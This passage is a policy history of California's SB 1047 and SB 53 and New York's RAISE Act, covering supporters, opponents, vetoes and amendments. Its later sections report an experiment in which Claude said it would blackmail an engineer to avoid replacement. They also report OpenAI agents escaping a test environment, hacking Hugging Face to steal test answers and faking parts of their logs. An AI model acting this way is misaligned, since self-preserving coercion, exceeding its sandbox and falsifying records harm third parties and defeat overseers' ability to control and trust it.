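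Two days later Lofgren, Khanna and six colleagues asked Newsom to veto the bill. The other signers were Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that the bill favored "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" over misinformation, disinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. They expected "very little public safety benefit" from it.

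In a statement that week, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quoted her as wanting California to lead in a way that protected "consumers, data, intellectual property and more". Her list has little in common with Lofgren's, and it describes a good AI law more than it claims which harms should come first.

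### Wiener's reply

Wiener had answered Lofgren on August 11, before the others spoke. Addressing the word "existential" first, he wrote that SB 1047 was about AI helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down the electric grid or the banking system, whatever anyone thought of stories about machines turning on people. Such events would be catastrophic without ending humanity, he argued, and President Biden's executive order on AI had dealt with the same dangers. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund likewise told KQED that people could support the bill without finding killer-robot scenarios plausible.

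This was a fair description of most of the bill. But Lofgren had some reason to use the word, because SB 1047 also covered a model that did great damage by acting on its own, which is much closer to loss of control, and one of the bill's sponsors belonged to the organization behind the 2023 statement on extinction.

The House members changed their wording afterwards. Their August 15 letter added "extreme misuse scenarios" to the first letter's "hypothetical existential risks." On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas without using the word "existential." They objected that the bill addressed "speculative misuse" rather than demonstrable misuse, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. The change brought their argument closer to the bill's text, though they did not credit Wiener with it and may have had other reasons.

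Wiener also pointed out that Congress often puts many proposals on one subject into a single package, while the California Legislature usually takes them one at a time, so nobody there expects one bill to solve every problem with a technology. This is a good answer to the charge that SB 1047 ignored discrimination, because by the same standard a bill on deepfakes would be at fault for ignoring bioweapons.

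He then listed nine other AI bills before the Legislature. Sorted by the harms Lofgren had named, they look like this:

| Harm in Lofgren's letter | Bills on Wiener's list |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | AB 2355, AB 2655 and AB 2839, on election material; AB 3211, on disclosure by chatbots; SB 942, on tools for identifying AI-generated content |
| Nonconsensual deepfakes | AB 1836, on replicas of dead performers; AB 1856, on sexual deepfakes; SB 933, on computer-generated child sexual abuse images |
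| Discrimination | AB 2930, on impact assessments for automated decision tools |
| Environmental impacts | None |
| Workforce displacement | None |

Wiener claimed only that the Legislature was working on the first three, which was true. Action on discrimination depended entirely on AB 2930, and he had no answer on job loss, the harm that mattered most to many union members. The nine bills were still only proposals in August, and five of them appear on the list of signed bills that Newsom's office issued on the day of the veto.

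The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration when Wiener wrote. That makes it hard to believe that SB 1047 had pushed present harms off the legislature's agenda, though the number of bills doesn't show how much time or effort each one got.

Wiener added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on present harms, though his letter didn't name them. This doesn't weaken Lofgren's objection, since she could sincerely want rules on deepfakes whatever the companies wanted. But opposition to both kinds of bill is relevant to the suspicion from 2023 that talk of catastrophe benefits AI companies by distracting from rules about their current products, because the companies that lobbied against both evidently didn't see a catastrophe bill as a comfortable alternative.

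Wiener also corrected two of Lofgren's claims. She had written that the bill was moving quickly, but he had published an outline in September 2023, and by August 2024 the bill had passed four policy committees, a fiscal committee and one floor vote. She had also read the shutdown duty as covering models already in other people's hands, which it did not. In response to the argument that Congress should handle the issue, Wiener told the San Francisco Chronicle that the TikTok ban was the only major technology law Congress had passed "since computers used floppy disks". The remark appears in Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

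### Encode's reply

Encode answered the eight signers and Pelosi the week after their statements. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi wrote that young activists had been warning about the technology industry for years, and that social media had already brought them rampant misinformation, "cratering mental health" and damage to democracy. The activists wanted lawmakers to act on AI "before the harms have occurred".

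Young people could say this with some authority because they had grown up with the results of waiting. Gandhi pointed out that Congress still had no law to reduce the harms of social media. Someone who wanted present harms dealt with first could argue from the same fact that lawmakers should catch up on existing harms before turning to harms that have not yet occurred. Gandhi answered that lawmakers should address both.

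Gandhi accused the House members of setting up a "false dichotomy", much as Encode had rejected a "false choice" in its letter to Congress the year before. He conceded that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes or misinformation, and that those harms needed their own laws. Encode was also working on pornographic deepfakes, civil liberties and the use of AI in warfare. His argument was more persuasive because Encode had started out by fighting algorithmic bias and so had a record on present harms.

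Gandhi also cited polls in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047 and 86 percent of voters nationally thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. These numbers might worry an elected official, but they are not evidence about what AI can do.

He was harsher about the source of the opposition's arguments, saying they echoed industry talking points, whether or not the members intended it. The arguments did resemble industry's, as the Chronicle's reporter also noticed, but that doesn't show that the members got their views from companies. Lofgren and Eshoo said they had relied instead on the Science Committee's own staff of scientists, engineers and lawyers, and on fifteen hearings since 2019 that dealt largely with AI risks. They also said that this staff routinely consulted people in industry, academics and government agencies.

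### The claim about evidence

Neither reply refuted Lofgren's claim that the evidence for catastrophe was thin. Wiener cited press reports that models were close to becoming dangerous in biology, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Wiener also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST all treated help with weapons as a risk to watch. This was evidence about where the technology was going, whereas Lofgren was talking about harm that had already happened, so she and Wiener could both be right.

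Gandhi went further and wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". He said that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and that researchers had modified GPT-4 to do some rudimentary hacking of websites. These signs of dangerous abilities were the kind of evidence needed to justify a bill about testing, but they were still far from mass casualties and would not have satisfied someone who wanted proof of actual harm.

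It is strange to ask for proof of actual harm here, because the first clear proof would be the catastrophe. A better standard would be whether tests show that a model gives real help to someone trying to cause one. Lofgren's stronger argument was that the tests were poor. She and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said that experts disagreed even about definitions. In their footnotes they cited Emily Bender, the linguist who had rejected the pause letter. They thought her October 2023 testimony to the Science Committee contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. They also cited a statistical study that questioned whether large models acquire new abilities suddenly. That study is weaker support than they suggested, since an ability that grows gradually can also become dangerous.

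On testing, supporters pointed out that NIST had published detailed recommendations in July, which Wiener accurately called a draft. They also noted that the largest companies had already promised the White House they would do this kind of testing, so Gandhi found it odd to call it impossible. The bill required only "reasonable care". These points answer the complaint that companies would not know what to do. They don't show that the tests would catch a dangerous model, but requiring companies to run them and keep records was one way to find out.

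The two sides were closer than they sounded on whether companies should have to disclose what they knew. Lofgren and Eshoo objected to penalties that rested on immature science, but they praised the public reporting requirements that Wiener had added in August because these would make frontier systems "and their true risks" more transparent.

They also argued that the way to prevent an AI-assisted biological or chemical weapon was through federal rules on the physical tools needed to make one, and neither reply addressed this. Instructions are no use without materials and equipment, so such rules are sensible whatever happens to AI. But they would do nothing about cyberattacks, which require only a computer, and they are no reason to avoid testing models as well.

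### Whether anyone changed position

The House Democrats had objected to the bill on behalf of people harmed by deepfakes and automation, but by late September a performers' union, two women's groups and several other unions supported it. So the people most likely to suffer present harms were not united behind the objection. Accountable Tech (2024) also welcomed the bill's passage through the Assembly, praising its safety testing and outside audits.

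None of the nine is known to have withdrawn their opposition, as Gandhi had asked. Lofgren and Eshoo still opposed the bill after the August amendments. After the bill passed, Pelosi said again, on KQED's *Forum*, that it "does not do the job". She also denied a Politico report that she opposed the bill because Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress.

The timing may explain some of this. SAG-AFTRA and the women's groups wrote to Newsom in September, weeks after the House members had taken their position. An endorsement also couldn't settle Lofgren's doubts about the evidence or open models.

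The House members had little visible effect on the Legislature either. The main amendments in August followed suggestions from Anthropic. According to Government Technology, Wiener dropped a planned new agency and the threat of perjury charges, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any damage occurred. None of the changes extended the bill to a harm on Lofgren's list. Both houses then passed it, with three votes more than needed to override a veto in the Senate but six fewer than needed in the Assembly.

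### The veto message

Newsom's first objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. This is nearly the opposite of Lofgren's objection, because if small models can also cause a catastrophe, the state needs a law against catastrophe that covers more models.

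Governor Newsom came closer to the present-harm objection when he wrote that the bill ignored whether people deploy a system in high-risk settings, let it make critical decisions, or give it sensitive data. Present-harm advocates had been asking for rules based on how systems are used. Andrew Ng had similarly told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". But where a system is deployed is a poor guide to the dangers SB 1047 was about, because someone who wants help with a pathogen could ask an ordinary chatbot in what looks like routine use.

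Newsom also wanted any law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Here he sounds like Lofgren, whose August 7 letter supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The same eight words appear in his veto message. His office may have taken them from her letter, or they may have been a stock phrase. Lofgren used them to contrast demonstrable risks with catastrophic ones, while Newsom used them to describe federal guidance on national security risks, which he evidently thought could be demonstrable too.

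Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He cited the bills he had signed on misinformation, deepfakes and other known risks as steps California had already taken, not as a reason to delay a law on catastrophic risk.

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 896, which told the state's Office of Emergency Services to study threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. His office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists it among 17 AI bills he signed that month. So he required a state agency to look into catastrophic risk but refused to require the same of the companies that might create it.

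In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and had called the risks urgent while advising caution. These criticisms can both hold, because a law can cover too few models and still regulate those too strictly. Wiener had a stronger point about timing when he said he would have welcomed this input while the bill could still be amended. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", which was too strong, given how much of the evidence was still a forecast. Gandhi returned to his August argument: "We don't have to choose when we deserve both."

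The bill's opponents welcomed the veto for different reasons. Roll Call reported that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thanked Newsom on X for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said that the federal government should make the rules on AI risk and base them on empirical data. She did not mention deepfakes, discrimination or any of the other harms she had accused the bill of ignoring.

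To get the analysis he wanted, Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. They delivered their final report on June 17, 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). By then Wiener was carrying a new frontier AI bill, SB 53.

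## SB 53: child-safety groups and labor back a narrower California law

SB 53 started as a modest bill about CalCompute and whistleblowers, and the California Senate passed it 37 to 0. In July 2025, three weeks after the governor's working group published its final report, Wiener added disclosure requirements for the largest AI companies. Child-safety groups, youth groups and labor organizations supported the enlarged bill, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. By then, amendments had removed the outside audits and some of the whistleblower protections, and had cut the maximum penalty by 90 percent.

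### From the working group's report to a disclosure bill

The working group's leaders summed up their advice as "trust but verify". Companies would keep choosing their own safety practices but would have to publish them, and the state would get some way to check their claims. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced much of SB 53 to this advice in its September 11 analysis.

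One of the group's examples was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI companies likewise know more about their models than outsiders do, and the group wanted them to share that knowledge with policymakers and independent experts. It also recommended that developers report serious incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. It suggested protecting whistleblowers who reveal dangerous but legal conduct, such as releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy.

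Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the new provisions on July 9 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Several California developers already tested their models and published safety policies voluntarily. Wiener said the bill would make those commitments legally binding and hold all the companies to the same requirements.

Thirty-four organizations and companies wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 7 to support SB 53. In the letter, which Encode (2025), formerly Encode Justice, posted, they quoted the working group's judgment that some risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, had "unclear but growing evidence", and argued that the bill would help gather more. This was a better answer to Lofgren's complaint about evidence than either Wiener or Encode had given in 2024. If nobody knows how dangerous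 the models are, lawmakers have a reason to make companies disclose what they find, as well as a reason not to tell them exactly what to do.

### What the final version required

The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also had to do one of three things:

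- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Falls in share prices did not count as damage, and neither did harm from information that was already public in much the same form.

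The threshold had been 100 people in July, so the bill became broader in this respect, but it became narrower in others. The July version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack. The final version covered a cyberattack only if a model carried it out without meaningful oversight, which apparently leaves out an attack that a hacker directs with a model's help. The final version also no longer counted damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so a chatbot that harmed many children in separate conversations would not meet the definition.

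The bill still used 10^26 operations to decide who was a frontier developer, but most of the duties fell on "large" frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They had to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, how they protect it from theft, and how they use outside evaluators. The state did not set the standards, but it could penalize a company for failing to follow its own framework.

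With each new model, a large developer had to publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it also had to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of models it used only internally. All frontier developers had to report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If lives were in immediate danger, they had to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They also could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

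Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 did not ban the release of unreasonably risky models or require a way to shut them down. A company could lawfully release a dangerous model if its own framework allowed the release and the company had been honest about the risks.

### Who supported the bill

The September 11 analysis lists 56 registered supporters. Three entries are variations on Encode's name, which leaves 54 separate organizations. They divide roughly as follows by main activity.

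| Kind of supporter | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 3 | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, Iron Workers |
| Youth and child safety | 14 | Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode |
| Digital rights and technology accountability | 8 | Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action, Tech Oversight California |
| Catastrophic risk and AI safety | 14 | Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, Secure AI Project |
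| Companies and investors | 8 | Anthropic, Elicit, Trevi Digital Assets Fund |
| Other | 7 | Economic Security California Action, Indivisible California StateStrong, University of California |

Encode could be counted as either a present-harm or a catastrophic-risk group, since it began as a youth movement against biased algorithms and by 2025 was a leading campaigner on catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, signed the August 7 letter for Encode. Encode sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047.

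Labor, youth, child-safety and digital-rights groups made up 25 of SB 53's 54 listed supporters, and catastrophic-risk groups made up 14. The count doesn't measure influence, because a state labor federation is one entry, and so is a small research organization. But the list is much more varied than the one for SB 1047's April 2024 Senate hearing.

Labor also endorsed the bill earlier, while legislators could still change the text. The state federation and the Iron Workers both signed the August 7 letter, which listed outside audits among the bill's provisions. The September amendments deleted the audits against the signers' wishes.

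The three labor organizations supported SB 53, but they may not have approved of every cut or even had time to consider the final version. The amendments appeared in print only days before the September hearing, and committee staff warned that some advocates might not have updated their positions.

SAG-AFTRA is not on the list, and neither are NOW and Fund Her, the women's groups that wrote to Newsom about SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA did not sign either of the coalition's letters and is not known to have taken a position on SB 53 elsewhere. In March 2025 it was promoting AB 412, a bill it sponsored with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. That bill, which is much closer to performers' ordinary concerns, would have required developers to be more open about the copyrighted works they used in training.

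The union's absence suggests that the performers' support in 2024 was for one bill and did not commit the union to the next. It is not evidence that the union had changed its mind about catastrophic risk, because famous actors had less to contribute in 2025. The 2024 bill's supporters had to persuade a reluctant governor, and actors could help with that, whereas the 2025 bill followed advice the governor had commissioned.

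### The letter of September 24

After the bill passed, 23 groups wrote to Newsom asking him to sign it. Encode (2025) posted the letter and was its first signer, followed by Design It For Us, a youth coalition. Most of the others worked on child safety or with young people, including Common Sense Media, the Children's Advocacy Institute, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education. A few digital-rights groups and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, also signed, but no union did. Eighteen of the 23 groups were already on the committee's list.

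The signers began with their years of work on the harm done by social media, which they said had "irreparably damaged the lives of an entire generation of young people". Policymakers had failed to foresee that damage fifteen years earlier. The signers argued that the companies that had built social media were now leading the race to build advanced AI, and that the state should not repeat the mistake.

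Supporters of SB 1047 had made the same comparison as one argument among several. Here it was the whole argument, and it undermines the idea that present and future harms compete. The damage these groups deal with every day was once a future risk that somebody could have called speculative. A group that deals with the results of late regulation has a direct interest in regulating the next technology earlier.

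The comparison also suited a disclosure bill better than it had suited SB 1047, because much of the complaint against social media companies is that they knew about the damage and did not tell anyone. The signers named two whistleblowers, Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, who might have come forward years sooner if the law had protected them. The working group had made a similar argument about tobacco.

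But SB 53 would not have protected someone in Haugen's position, because it protects employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the bill's own disclosure rules, and damage to teenagers' mental health is neither. A law modeled on SB 53 would have required an early social media company to publish its plans for preventing mass deaths, but the company could have complied without mentioning depression or addiction. The signers were right that early disclosure could have helped, but SB 53 does not require the kind of disclosure they needed.

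They also blurred this difference when they wrote that it was more important to ensure the most advanced AI systems were safe because millions of young people use them through existing online services. Children's exposure to chatbots is a good reason for rules about chatbots and children, but it has little to do with whether a model can help build a nerve agent.

The claim about "the same companies" is also weak. It fits Meta and Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not build the social media platforms these groups had been fighting. The signers could have made their argument without it, because the failure they described was mainly the government's.

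Much of the letter repeats the August 7 letter almost word for word. One passage still says companies would report incidents to the attorney general, as in the older version of the bill, although an earlier paragraph correctly names the Office of Emergency Services. Encode or another organizer probably supplied the technical sections and the child-safety groups agreed to them. The opening about social media was new and is the best evidence of why these groups wanted to join.

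### What each partner got

Catastrophic-risk groups won the bill's main provisions, which would require developers to publish safety plans, follow them, assess catastrophic risk before release, and report the worst incidents. These duties were weaker than SB 1047's, but no American state had imposed them before.

Labor's most concrete gain was in CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster. A 14-member consortium would plan it, and the Speaker of the Assembly would appoint three of the members from "impacted workforce labor organizations". The consortium's report had to recommend ways to give the current public-sector workforce priority in building and running the cluster, analyze the state's technology workforce, and propose fair routes into it. These terms matter more to unions with members in state jobs, such as SEIU, than the bill's provisions on pathogens.

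The gain is still small. Under the July version, consortium members would be reimbursed for expenses but not paid, and the consortium would dissolve once it submitted its report, due by January 1, 2027. None of this would happen unless the Legislature funded it. The bill did not address layoffs or automated management, and Newsom vetoed SB 7, a separate bill on employers' use of automated decision systems, the same season. The three seats also do not prove that unions traded their support for them, and a union seeking a good trade could have asked for more.

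SB 53 again required only a plan for CalCompute, the computing cluster that Economic Security California Action wanted. The bill gave the University of California, a registered supporter, first claim on hosting the cluster and permission to accept private donations for it. The Future of Life Institute supported SB 53 even though it had wanted limits on such donations in 2024.

The bill gave the child-safety groups nothing specific to children. They could hope for one of the three consortium seats meant for ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest representatives, but otherwise they gained the same information as everyone else. A direct exchange of favors, at least within this bill, is therefore a poor explanation for their support. They may have expected Encode's help on other bills, or they may have believed what they wrote about social media.

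### Whom the cuts hurt

Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Committee staff said the cuts were a response to opponents' concerns.

The July version required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. Catastrophic-risk groups lost most when this requirement was dropped, because the audits would have provided much of the verification in "trust but verify". Unions and parents' groups also lost, because they don't employ people who can judge whether a company has tested a model properly. Without auditors, they depend on the company's account or on an ally's reading of it. The audits would have covered only the safety protocols, so they would not have examined bias or harm to children.

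The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, including many of the outsiders best placed to notice a problem, such as auditors and "red-teamers", who look for ways to make a model misbehave before the public finds them. SB 1047 had protected these contractors. Among employees, the final version of SB 53 protected only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who came across evidence of danger in other work might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the law's protections. The changes were a loss for labor because unions routinely work to protect workers from retaliation.

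The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The reduction hurt everyone relying on the law to change companies' behavior, especially groups with no other influence over the companies.

Smaller changes affected particular allies. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project lost public access to assessments of the models that companies use internally. Campaigners in cities could no longer seek stricter local rules, because the bill overrode local regulation of frontier models. Incidents now counted mostly if they had killed or injured someone, which became important the following summer.

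### What became of the present-harms objection

The nine registered opponents were all business groups. Five opposed SB 53 outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The other four, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further.

The analysis prints one letter from opponents, written jointly by the California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The three groups complained that by exempting smaller companies the bill neglected "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful model. They did not argue that lawmakers should deal with deepfakes or discrimination first, or call catastrophic harm hypothetical. A year earlier the California Chamber had publicized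 a statement dismissing SB 1047's benefits as hypothetical.

The working group's report had also cautioned against using a developer's size to decide who is covered, giving the same reason and the same example as the business groups. But it is hard to believe that these groups wanted small companies regulated. The argument may have appealed to them because Newsom had used a similar one in his veto message.

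They also feared that hackers or foreign governments would obtain the confidential reports sent to the state. They thought existing law already protected whistleblowers. They wanted Wiener to make clear that a developer was not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized.

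Committee staff still distinguished between present and speculative harms. They listed deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs as risks that had "already had real-world impacts", and described loss of control as a matter of ongoing scientific debate.

The wider coalition is one possible explanation. Opposing a bill on behalf of children and workers is awkward when Common Sense Media and the state labor federation support it. But labor and ParentsTogether had also supported SB 1047, and critics still raised the objection then.

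The more important change was probably in the bill. SB 53 partly addressed Lofgren's other complaints about SB 1047, since it prescribed no test, did not restrict model releases, and capped the penalty at an amount a large company would hardly notice. The business groups thanked Wiener for the amendments, and Anthropic contrasted the bill favorably with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Opponents who no longer expected the bill to do much damage would have had less need for a sweeping argument against it.

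New evidence may also have helped. The staff described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude indicated that it would blackmail an engineer after being told that the engineer was about to replace it. Such tests are artificial, but their results were stronger evidence than Wiener could cite in August 2024.

The cuts to the bill best explain why the business groups changed their argument, but they don't explain why 14 youth and child-safety groups supported it. Those groups could have stayed silent, or asked the Legislature to spend its time on chatbots for children. The social media comparison better explains why groups that might have raised the present-harms objection didn't.

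### The signing and the law's first year

The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), quoted Newsom, Wiener and the working group's three leaders, but no union or child-safety group. Newsom praised the law for balancing protection with growth, and Wiener thanked the governor's administration for helping to refine it. Newsom did not say whether the wider coalition had influenced his decision.

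The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, which had supported it, accused OpenAI of breaking it by violating the company's own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied, Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law required so little. He said a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

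SB 53 faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, which was meant to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that some of them faked parts of their activity logs. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

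The July 2025 version of the bill might have covered it. That version included any loss of control that damaged property, and any case where a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, unless the deception came during a test designed to provoke it. After the September amendments, the bill covered loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury, and deception only if it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. These changes, made to reduce opposition to the bill, may therefore have exempted the first major incident of the kind its supporters had warned about.

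That August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law by covering models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described the company as the first major laboratory to ask for changes. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener thought Newsom should have signed SB 1047 in the first place.

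On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop stronger safety rules, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He also told them to speed up work on two new auditing laws. SB 813 creates state-approved organizations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses (2026) pointed out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

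In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory had found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

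SB 53 has had more success as a model for other laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, co-wrote the paper, so the assessment comes partly from people with a stake in the idea. The paper calls the law "a critical first step" and says California should improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027, so the public cannot yet judge how much companies have been reporting.

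On November 18, Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond SB 53 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human input. Several of these ideas resemble parts of SB 1047 that Newsom rejected, and the independent testing goes further than the audits lawmakers cut from SB 53.

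## The RAISE Act: parents and labor groups in New York

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025. The bill was stricter than SB 53, the law California adopted that fall. Parents, a union president and an arts organization urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. She signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with a version of SB 53.

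### The bill as it passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan and State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. It also covered some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation.

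"Critical harm" meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before deploying a frontier model, a company had to write a safety plan, publish it with redactions, and let the state attorney general see it almost in full on request. It also had to put safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and this ban covered most internal use as well as public release.

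Companies had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. The theft of a model, the failure of a critical safety control, or a model acting without a user's request would count even if no one was hurt, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

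The bill did not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, though earlier drafts had done both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Open States, which tracks legislation, records amendments on June 3 and June 9. Whistleblower protection had been the provision of SB 1047 most directly useful to union members.

### Bores's case for the bill

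Bores had worked for the data company Palantir and several startups, and had a master's degree in machine learning. In October 2025, he said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023, and that some were releasing models without publishing safety reports. He called this a potential market failure, because a company under pressure to raise money or meet a profit target has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. A legal minimum would let each company keep its promises without worrying that a competitor was breaking them.

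That explains why voluntary promises might fail, but it doesn't show that the danger is serious. The sponsors relied partly on the companies for evidence of danger. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. The same release mentioned scams run from Cambodia and the surveillance of citizens in China. Those harms were documented, but ordinary scams and surveillance would not have met the bill's definition of critical harm.

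Gounardes also made a child-safety argument from the start. On the day the bill passed, he compared using powerful AI without safeguards to letting a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags (Gounardes, 2025). Two years earlier he had won measures to protect children online, and he told Transformer he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought those measures. Parents' groups therefore had a reason to trust him before he asked them to support a bill about bioweapons.

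### Labor, arts and youth supporters

The names of the bill's supporters come mostly from letters, opinion articles and action alerts, so any list is incomplete. Transformer reported broad support from "labor groups" but didn't name them. It also reported a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill.

The clearest labor argument came from Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of professional staff in state government. *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, November 14, 2025) began with public employees' duty to keep people "protected and healthy" rather than the threats to their jobs that a union president might have been expected to raise. Bores and Spence wrote that AI could help cure diseases and help government workers do their jobs, but that without controls it created risks "that no one should have to shoulder".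 The state AFL-CIO, New York's main labor federation, posted the article, which is weaker evidence of support than a formal endorsement.

According to a *2025 end of session report*, New York passed legislation separate from the RAISE Act to prevent layoffs of public employees when state and local governments, public universities and school districts adopt AI. It took effect on December 19.

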